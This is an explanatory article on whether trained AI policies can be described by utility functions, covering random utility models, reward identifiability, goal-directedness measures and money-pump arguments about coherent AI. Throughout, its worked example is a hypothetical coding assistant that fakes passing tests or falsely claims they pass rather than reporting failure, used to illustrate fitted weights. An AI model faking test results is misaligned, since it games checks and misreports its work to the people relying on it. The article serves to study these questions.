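# Utility-function models of AI values and the behaviour of trained policies

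## What does it mean to say that a trained AI has a utility function?

A utility function assigns a number to each option a chooser has, such that the chooser picks options with higher numbers, or picks them more often. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe people and firms, and AI safety researchers have borrowed them to describe trained systems. For example, they might say that a coding program that fakes its test results puts more weight on passing than on honesty. These descriptions are appealing because they are compact. If a few numbers captured what a system favours, anyone who knew them could predict how it would behave in untested situations, including those too dangerous to test.

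### Policy, reward and utility

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train language models, defines a policy as a function that maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. The book's simplest example is a thermostat that learns by trial and error. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and one policy it might learn is "on below 70°F, otherwise off". For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the reply.

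Reward is the score the training process assigns to an action. For the thermostat, the score is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. When training stops, the scoring stops too, but the policy keeps switching the heater on and off. Its rule, "on below 70", doesn't include the two-degree band or compute a score.

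Utility, by contrast, describes the policy that training has produced. The literature often conflates the two. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, lists reward functions, loss functions and value functions as equivalents of utility functions in AI systems. That does little harm if a system reliably achieves whatever objective its designer wrote down. For a trained network, however, it assumes without testing that the learned behaviour favours what the training process scored. The word "value" is also ambiguous. As Lambert points out, in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) a value is a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of how to align AI with human intentions it is a moral or ethical principle.

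### What the numbers attach to, and how much they mean

A utility function over outcomes scores states of the world, so an action's utility depends only on the outcomes it may lead to. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. A utility function over actions scores the action itself, so a lie can lower an option's score even if it changes nothing afterwards. A utility function over whole histories scores the entire sequence of situations and actions.

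Suppose a coding assistant finishes a session with a working program. An outcome utility depends only on the program. An action utility can also depend on whether the final report was truthful, and a history utility can also depend on whether the assistant deleted a failing test an hour earlier and later put it back. Each added dependence makes the function easier to fit to the assistant's behaviour but less informative. With whole histories, the fit can become trivial, because there is always a function that assigns 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else.

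An ordinal utility function records only the order in which a chooser ranks the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the chooser's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that the chooser ranks any two options, with ties allowed. Transitivity means that a chooser who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Any numbers that preserve the order represent the same preferences, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 carry the same information as 1, 2 and 300.

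A cardinal utility function also records how far apart the options are. The standard way to measure these distances is with lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer the traveller a choice between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery between the other two cities, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale, but the relative sizes of the gaps are not.

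This procedure assumes that the traveller judges a lottery by its expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their chances. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a chooser acts as if maximising the expected value of some cardinal utility function if and only if the chooser's preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Continuity means that the chooser is always indifferent between a middling option and some lottery over a better option and a worse one. Independence means that mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, at the same chance, never reverses the preference between them. The theorem does not specify what the function favours or whether the chooser calculates anything with it.

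### Features, weights and noisy choices

A system that writes text has far more possible replies than anyone could score one by one. One way to shrink the problem is to describe each action by its features, such as being honest or making the tests pass, and to suppose that its utility is a weighted sum of them:

U(a) = w·φ(a) = w₁φ₁(a) + w₂φ₂(a) + …

Here a is an action, φ(a) lists its feature values, and w lists the feature weights. A weight is the amount one unit of a feature adds to an action's utility, or subtracts from it if the weight is negative.

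A coding assistant that has failed to repair a bug can fake a passing test or report the failure honestly. Faking scores 1 on "tests pass" and 0 on "honest", while reporting scores 0 and 1. If passing has a weight of 1 and honesty a weight of 2, faking has a utility of 1 and reporting a utility of 2. An assistant that always chose the option with higher utility would report the failure every time. But language models usually draw their replies at random from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce an honest report on one run and a faked test on the next.

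Random utility models handle this by adding noise. In the family that Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, describe, each option has a fixed underlying score. At every choice each score receives a fresh random addition, and the option with the larger total wins. Large gaps between scores usually survive the noise, while small ones often do not. The best-known member of the family is the Bradley–Terry rule:

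P(A over B) = σ(U(A) − U(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the two utilities are equal. Zermelo introduced the rule in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). It is also the basis of chess Elo ratings.

In the coding example the gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the assistant reports honestly in about 73 runs out of 100 and fakes the test in the rest. Adding 10 to both utilities would change nothing, because only the gap matters. Doubling both weights would widen the gap to 2 and raise the rate of honest reporting to 0.88. The size of the weights therefore measures how consistently the policy chooses, which it could not do in an ordinal function. But the unit comes from the noise, not from lotteries, so a utility fitted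 this way may differ from the one in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Mazeika and colleagues had to check separately whether the two matched, by comparing the fitted utility of a lottery with the average utility of its prizes.

One choice cannot determine both weights, because weights of 5 and 6 would give the same 0.73 as weights of 1 and 2. We can now add a case in which the assistant can also repair the bug.

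| Option | Tests pass | Honest | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake a passing test | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Report failure honestly | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Repair the bug | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The repair and the honest report differ only in whether the tests pass, so an observer can infer from how often the assistant prefers the repair (0.73 again) that passing has a weight of 1. From how often it prefers reporting to faking, the observer can infer that honesty weighs 1 more than passing. The observer can then use both weights to predict a choice not yet seen: the assistant should prefer repairing to faking with probability 0.88. If it did so in only 60 of 100 runs, the model would be wrong, or would at least lack a feature that matters, such as effort.

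The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, uses noise with a different shape. Bradley–Terry corresponds to noise from the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on one side, and Thurstone's model to normal, bell-shaped noise. That change alone matters little in practice, as *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018) notes. The version that Mazeika and colleagues fitted has a more consequential addition, which is a separate variance for each option. If x has mean utility μ(x) and variance s²(x), then

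P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s²(x) + s²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. Suppose reporting and faking have mean utilities of 2 and 1 and a variance of 1 each. The chance of an honest report is then 0.76. Raise the variance of faking to 8 and the chance drops to 0.63, although the means have not moved. A Thurstonian fit can thus attribute erratic choices either to a small gap or to an option whose utility fluctuates a great deal. Bradley–Terry can attribute them only to a small gap.

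Both models assume that in any pair, the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time. They can therefore fail, because they rule out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, along with the assumption that a single score determines preference, and warns that these assumptions often don't hold in practice.

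### How a language model acquires its policy

The Bradley–Terry rule is also used during training, to describe how people judge the model's replies. Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

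In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the network on example questions with good answers, and it learns the format of a helpful reply. For preference optimisation, which follows, people or other AI models compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. In the classic method, developers use these comparisons and the Bradley–Terry rule to fit a reward model, a separate network that scores any reply. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference policy, which is the model before that round of training. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

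In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and only about 10,000 prompts for this stage. Lambert reports that by 2026 reinforcement learning took a growing share of the computing power used for leading models, and several developers were training groups of specialist models and merging their skills into one final network. Developers follow no fixed recipe, and many different training signals shape a finished policy.

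A reward model is a utility function of a kind, since it summarises the choices of the people who compared the replies. Mazeika and colleagues warn against mistaking it for the language model's own values. The coding example shows how the two can differ. A developer who rewards passing tests, using a checker that cannot detect a fake, has in effect written a reward with a weight of 1 on passing and 0 on honesty. The policy that enters this training has a weight of 1 on passing and 2 on honesty. Definitions alone cannot establish what the training does to those weights, which requires mathematics and experiment.

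### Summary, prediction and mechanism

Someone who says that a trained AI has a utility function may mean that the function summarises the system's past choices, that it predicts the system's future choices, or that the network represents the function internally and uses it to choose. People often shift between these claims, though each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that a utility function summarises the AI's choices, and philosophers have long disputed how much such a summary matters. On the view popular among economists, a preference is simply a disposition to choose. Completeness then holds automatically wherever the chooser must pick something, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and an experiment that accepts only "A" or "B" as an answer forces a pick. Most philosophers hold instead that a preference is a judgement that explains the choice. Chawla and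 colleagues say that a language model's behaviour may look as if it came from a preference ordering, but they claim nothing about the mechanism. Even so, a summary can be a real finding if it describes many choices with few numbers. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* form 124,750 pairs, but a Thurstonian model has only 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome, so it could not fit choices that had no order.

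The least demanding test of a utility function's predictions is to fit it on some pairs and forecast the answers to held-out pairs in the same format. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) treats this as a sanity check, and all 28 of its fitted rankings forecast more than 85 percent of held-out choices correctly. Its main test was whether a model does better work in a competition when winning would bring about an outcome it ranks highly. The rankings that predicted stated choices did not predict effort well. A utility function can therefore predict answers to one kind of question without being much use for predicting behaviour elsewhere.

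Behaviour alone is not enough to support the claim about mechanism. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple statistical readouts of a network's internal activity, to predict the fitted utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to choices. This is good evidence that the information is present, but weaker evidence that the network uses it to choose, because a network can carry information it never uses. Testing whether it does requires altering the internal activity and checking whether the choices change. *The Value Axis* (2026) reports causal evidence of this sort for Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. It identifies a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks the model's estimate of how well it will do on its current task, and that influences whether it stays with an approach or changes course.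 Despite the name, this estimate of progress does not rank options such as faking a test and admitting failure, so it is not a utility function in the sense at issue here.

How a trained system chooses its actions matters even to someone who cares only about behaviour, because it affects what the system does when conditions change. A utility function that scores room temperatures by their closeness to 70°F fits what the trained thermostat does in an ordinary house. If the wiring were reversed so that "on" cooled the room, a system that knew about the change and chose actions by the temperature it expected would reverse its switching. The thermostat's learned rule, "on below 70", would keep making a cold room colder, which is the opposite of the behaviour predicted from the fitted utility function.

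Developers keep training language models further and deploying them in settings that the training did not cover. The questions to ask about a trained system are therefore when a utility function adds anything to a list of its past choices, what assumptions about options, features and noise the function depends on, and how well it predicts behaviour after fine-tuning and out of distribution (in situations unlike those met in training). The same questions apply to other descriptions, such as a set of learned habits like the thermostat's or the mixture of several competing rankings that Chawla and colleagues propose.

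## Can any behaviour at all be described as maximising a utility function?

Yes, if the utility function may score whole histories. Take any policy that always picks the same action after the same history, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns 1 at every step, the most any policy could earn, so it maximises U. The construction works for a chess program, a thermostat, or a robot that only twitches. It also covers policies that choose at random. If U(h, a) is the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy takes a after h, the Bradley–Terry rule reproduces the policy's choice rates between any two options. For the coding assistant that reports a failure honestly in 73 runs out of 100, reporting has a utility of −0.31 and faking has a utility of −1.31, the same gap of 1 as before.

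### Why the trivial function predicts nothing

An observer can write down this function for a new situation only if they already know what the policy does there. Suppose someone has watched 100 coding sessions. One function of this kind fits all 100 and assigns 1 to an honest report in session 101, while another fits them equally well and assigns 1 to a fake report. The observations give no reason to prefer either function, because each has a separate entry for every situation, and the entries for the first 100 sessions don't constrain the entry for session 101.

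A utility function has content when it rules out some behaviour. Suppose the assistant has a fourth option, to leave the tests failing and claim that they pass, which scores 0 on both "tests pass" and "honest". Four options make six pairs, so an assistant that always answers a given pair the same way could answer them in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If each option has a single utility, whatever it is paired with, and there are no ties, only 24 of those patterns are possible, one for each ranking of the options. If the utility is also a weighted sum of the two features, only eight are possible, because the ranking depends only on the signs of the two weights and which is larger in absolute value. Any of the other 56 patterns would refute that model. With ten options, rankings account for only about one in ten million of the possible patterns.

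These restrictions hold only if the observer keeps the list of options fixed. No utility function over A, B and C fits an assistant that picks A over B, B over C and C over A. But an observer who counts "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different outcomes can fit a utility function to this cycle, or to any other pattern of choices. A serious test therefore requires fixing the options and features in advance, using one function across all situations, and checking it against choices that were not used to fit it.

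Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the trivial function to criticise a well-known argument about advanced AI. The argument holds that a very capable system will be coherent, that a coherent system maximises expected utility, and that such a system will pursue its goals in dangerous ways. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out Shah's objection. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not show that a system is goal-directed. The twitching robot, one of Shah's examples, maximises a function that assigns 1 to each twitch, but it doesn't steer the world towards anything and won't gather resources to twitch for longer.

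Shah did not conclude that AI systems will lack goals. Developers may well build goal-directed systems because such systems are useful, but this is a claim about developers and training that does not follow from the theorem alone. The *Comment* accepts the argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Their dispute is partly about whether others could exploit an incoherent system.

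### Many functions fit the same behaviour

Even with a fixed list of options, more than one utility function usually fits the observed behaviour. This is an old problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. In this field, "reward" means whatever the observed system appears to pursue, so it plays the role of a utility function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000, in one of the field's first papers, that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than any other and every policy is optimal.

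Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains when an observer has unlimited data. One source of it is potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ assigns any number to each state (zero to states where the task ends), and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. Suppose a coding assistant writes tests and then finishes the program. The original reward function gives 10 for the finished program and nothing otherwise. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 when the tests are written but the program is unfinished, and 0 otherwise. The new function adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for writing the tests and subtracts 5 one step later. Discounted to the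 start, that loss is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the changes cancel. The new function seems to describe an assistant that likes having tests, and the original an assistant that uses them only as a means, but both produce the same behaviour.

Another source of ambiguity is chance. If an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 give the same average as rewards of 100 and −98, and the policy depends only on the average. How much ambiguity remains depends on what the observer sees:

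| What the observer sees | What stays undetermined, according to Skalse and colleagues |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Noisy choices, with better actions exponentially more likely | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for impossible events |
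| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | The scale and the rewards for impossible events, and in some environments much of the spacing between rewards |

Noisy comparisons determine a utility function more precisely than error-free ones, because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart the options are in utility. However, Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. An observer who assumes the wrong form will misjudge the differences in utility.

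Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants to predict behaviour in the same environment, since functions that produce the same policy give the same predictions. It matters when the environment changes. Suppose the action that used to lead to X or Y with equal chance now always leads to X. The first reward function now gives the action a value of 1, the second gives it 100, and others that fit the old behaviour equally well could give it any value. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the reward may depend on which outcome occurs, and the observer's data cannot distinguish functions that divide the same expected reward differently among outcomes, the inferred reward is unconstrained for every action whose consequences have changed. They suggest gathering data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. In the example, it would help to observe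 the policy's choices in an environment where X and Y occur separately.

### Preferences cannot be separated from irrationality

Observing a system in more environments helps only if the observer knows how the system turns its preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, do not assume this knowledge. Their paper concerns an AI that tries to learn what a human wants, but the mathematics applies to any policy. They split a policy π into a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the system's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

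For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, namely the one that returns π whatever reward it receives. So behaviour alone rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three simple pairs that always fit. Applied to a coding assistant that always reports its failures, they look like this:

| System | Utility of reporting | Utility of faking | How it chooses | What it does |
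|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agent | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest utility | Reports |
| Anti-rational agent | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest utility | Reports |
| Rule-follower | 0 | 0 | Follows "report failures" and ignores utility | Reports |

The rational agent has the trivial utility function again, which assigns 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational agent has the opposite preferences and always acts against them. Nobody could tell the three agents apart by watching them in more situations, because all three can be defined to match whatever the policy does there.

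The usual preference for the simplest explanation cannot rule out any of the three pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying a pair's planner to its reward generates the policy, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three pairs needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum. Any pair (p, R) also has a double negative (−p, −R), with the opposite reward and a planner that reverses whatever reward it receives. A preference for simplicity cannot separate the two, because their programs differ by only a couple of minus signs.

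They also argued that a sensible account of what a human wants would be considerably more complex than these three. For example, it would have to specify why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. This is a conjecture, and weaker than the rest of their argument. Human behaviour is complicated, so a sensible account could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate it. But the double negative would be a problem even if the conjecture were false.

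Armstrong and Mindermann did not think the problem was hopeless. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few such assumptions about planners and rewards would let an observer infer the rest from data. Researchers who fit random utility models to language models already make one, that the system picks higher-utility options more often. This excludes the fully anti-rational agent by definition. It still allows some variants, such as an agent that dislikes honesty but misjudges which of its reports are honest, so the observer also needs some idea of what the system believes.

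All the pairs that fit a policy make the same predictions about that policy, so the theorem limits prediction less than it may seem to. It matters more when the policy changes. Suppose further training made each system in the table better at getting what it favours, without changing its utilities. The rational agent would keep reporting failures, while the anti-rational agent would start faking tests. An observer who had seen only the original behaviour could not tell which to expect.

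### Measuring how much a goal adds

If every system has some utility function, a more useful question is how much better a goal predicts its behaviour than a description without one. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in treating a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They compare "devices", which map inputs directly to outputs, with "agents", which choose actions that serve some goal. Each device and each goal gets a prior weight, and the observer averages the probability that each family gives to the observed actions. If the two families start out equally likely, then

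P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent and M_device are those averages. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contains a neural network that plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would mostly list a great many weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. But those words predict a move only for someone who can work out which moves win.

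Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device family contained rules that set the triangle's direction based on its last move and the square in front of it. The agent family contained four goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds in favour of a device were more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds in favour of an agent were about 940 to one. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because the device family predicted that path even less well than the agent family did.

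The result depends on which descriptions the observer compares. On one run the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. The method strongly favoured the device description when agents were limited to a single goal, but it favoured the agent description by an even larger margin when agents could switch goals. A comparison between two descriptions also always favours one of them, even when neither is any good. On another run the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, and the method gave a probability of 0.92 that it was a device, although both families of descriptions had predicted its moves slightly worse than uniform guessing among the four directions would have done.

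MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use random guessing as the baseline. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts from a utility function U and asks how well it can predict a policy if the observer may choose how competent the system is. For a single decision among n options,

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ]

where π_β(a | s) is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of a in s), and E is the average over what the policy actually does. The number β measures competence. At zero the predicted policy is random, and as β grows it approaches perfect maximisation. For each level of expected utility, this formula gives the most random policy that achieves it, so the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal.

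In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. If it moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 80 percent, for an average log probability of 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each direction 50 percent yields log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change the score, because halving β compensates for it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since β can be negative. MEG therefore shows that the cheese matters to the mouse's behaviour, but it would need an added sign to show whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

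Success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues showed this in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge by enlarging the target area from one square to four. As the target grew, the MEG of the optimal policy for the true reward fell, because more policies would have done well. When they searched instead for the utility function that best fitted the policy, MEG stayed higher. The policy always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted it better than the task's true reward did.

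The trivial function is a problem for MEG too. With a flexible enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little. A more informative test would use something that the text affects but does not contain, such as whether a program runs or whether a file still exists after the session. This is harder because the method requires running alternative policies in the same environment, and the calculation may be intractable for large systems. MEG also describes a policy only in the situations tested. A goal that predicts behaviour there may only correlate with one that would also predict it elsewhere.

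Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. A mouse that follows a fixed reflex towards the smell of cheese gets the same MEG as one that plans a route. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead compares two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. A policy's score is its probability under the more goal-directed method divided by its probability under the other.

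### Prediction per parameter

A fair comparison between a utility function and other descriptions of a policy must account for both accuracy and flexibility. The best description predicts unseen choices most accurately for the number of adjustable parameters it uses.

Consider again the observer who has to predict, from the coding assistant's other choices, how often it will repair the bug rather than fake a test. Suppose the true rate is the 88 percent that the two weights imply. The observer could use any of three models:

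| Model | Fitted numbers | Predicted rate of repair | Average log probability of the unseen choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of past choice rates | 2 | 50% (a guess) | −0.69 |
| "Take the more honest option 73% of the time" | 1 | 73% | −0.43 |
| Weights on passing and honesty | 2 | 88% | −0.37 |

The list of past choices fits those choices perfectly but does no better than chance on the new pair. The honesty rule does much better, using a single number. The weighted utility does better still, using two. The improvement is too small to notice on one choice, but over 100 choices it adds up to odds of about 800 to one in favour of the weights, which easily justifies the second number.

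Counting fitted numbers understates a model's flexibility if the observer picked its features after seeing the data. The observer can explain a surprising fake by adding the feature "the deadline was close", and a surprising honest report by adding "the user seemed friendly", until the model fits every choice so far. With enough such additions, the weighted sum becomes the trivial function again.

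## Do arguments from exploitation show that capable AI must maximise expected utility?

Not on their own, although they give some reason to expect training to push AI in that direction. The question matters because a utility function over a fixed list of options rules out most patterns of choice. If every capable AI had to have one, we would know something about systems that nobody has built yet. Two early writers on AI risk, Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued for roughly this conclusion:

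1. If an agent does not act as if it maximises expected utility, someone can lead it to a sure loss through trades that it willingly accepts.
2. Sufficiently capable AI will avoid sure losses.
3. So sufficiently capable AI will act as if it maximises expected utility.

In *agi 08 talk the basic ai drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), Omohundro describes a system as exploited when it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. Philosophers call a series of trades that exploits an agent this way a money pump.

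### Two money pumps

The simplest money pump exploits a cycle of preferences. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the example of someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose an agent with these preferences has a slice of mushroom pizza and will pay one cent for any swap it likes. It pays to swap mushroom for pineapple, then pineapple for onion, then onion for mushroom. It now has the slice it started with and is three cents poorer, and a thousand rounds would cost it $30.

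No utility function over the toppings fits these preferences, because they are cyclic. Any of the six strict rankings of the toppings would stop the money pump, and the argument gives no reason to favour one over another.

Yudkowsky's other pump concerns gambles. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

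U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m)

The second requires 0.45 × U($5m) > 0.5 × U($1m). Doubling both sides gives 0.9 × U($5m) > U($1m), which contradicts the first.

To exploit this, a trader sets a switch to "certain $1 million" and announces a coin toss. Heads pays nothing, and tails pays whatever the switch shows. Before the toss, the agent faces a 50 percent chance of $1 million, so it pays a cent to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, the agent can again have $1 million for certain, so it pays another cent to move the switch back. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent would have been better off leaving the switch alone. These preferences violate independence, one of the four axioms in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

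### Incomplete preferences

Two examples do not establish the first premise, which covers every agent that fails to maximise expected utility. Its defenders often cite "coherence theorems". In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) checks the theorems they cite and concludes that none of them supports the premise. Thornley points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links expected utility to axioms about preferences and has nothing to do with losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky regards as the real argument, does link expected utility to avoiding needless losses, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

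Critics replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One critic gave a short proof that an agent immune to money pumps cannot have cyclic preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that an agent without cyclic preferences may still lack a utility function, because its preferences may be incomplete.

Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but an indifferent agent will prefer either option once it is slightly improved. For example, someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the egg would need the same utility as the album both with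 and without the dollar, even though the egg with the dollar is better.

When an experiment forces a choice, a preferential gap can look like indifference or noise. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) warns that a fully rational agent can look less than rational when it has to pick between options it cannot compare. Adding a dollar to one option gives a test for a gap. Suppose an agent picks the egg over the album half the time, and the egg with a dollar over the plain egg 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry rule then predicts that it will also pick the egg with a dollar over the album 95% of the time. An agent with a preferential gap might still pick the egg with a dollar over the album only half the time.

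Agents with gaps in their preferences face a different money pump, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested and Johan Gustafsson later developed. An agent that has the egg and the dollar may swap them for the album, since it prefers neither. For the same reason, it may then swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves it with what it had at the start minus the dollar.

But its preferences do not force it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that such an agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It would then keep the album after giving up the egg and the dollar. Thornley proves that this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The rule could conflict with the agent's preferences only if every later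 option were worse than something the agent had turned down earlier. An agent that foresaw this would have taken the earlier option.

As first stated, the rule fails in some cases where an agent turns down X for a gamble that looks better and the gamble goes badly. If someone then offers a slightly worse version of X, the agent should take it, but the rule forbids this. In the discussion of the post, Thornley therefore restricted the rule to cases in which the agent has learned nothing new since turning X down. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen has since formalised the idea as a decision rule that makes agents with incomplete preferences immune to money pumps.

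The first premise therefore fails as a general claim. Thornley notes that this also weakens the arguments for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for those axioms assume that the agent's preferences are complete. But Thornley has come to doubt that real AI systems will know in advance what trades they will be offered, and if they don't, some of the money pumps may work again.

### Replies in defence of completeness

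Some defenders of completeness argue that only outward behaviour matters, and that an agent that remembers what it turned down and acts consistently with it will look more and more like an agent with complete preferences. Thornley agrees that this could happen after enough varied choices, but says it might take a very long time or never happen. For example, an agent that has chosen the egg over the album must refuse to trade the egg for a damaged album, but it can still lack a preference between the egg and an album with a dollar inside. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sides with the defenders, suspecting that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to model behaviour.

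A different defence is that agents with incomplete preferences waste opportunities, even if nobody can money-pump them. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) picture such an agent as a committee of two people, John and David, who share a pizza. They receive random offers to change the topping and accept only if both prefer the new one.

| Topping | Utility for David | Utility for John |
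|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

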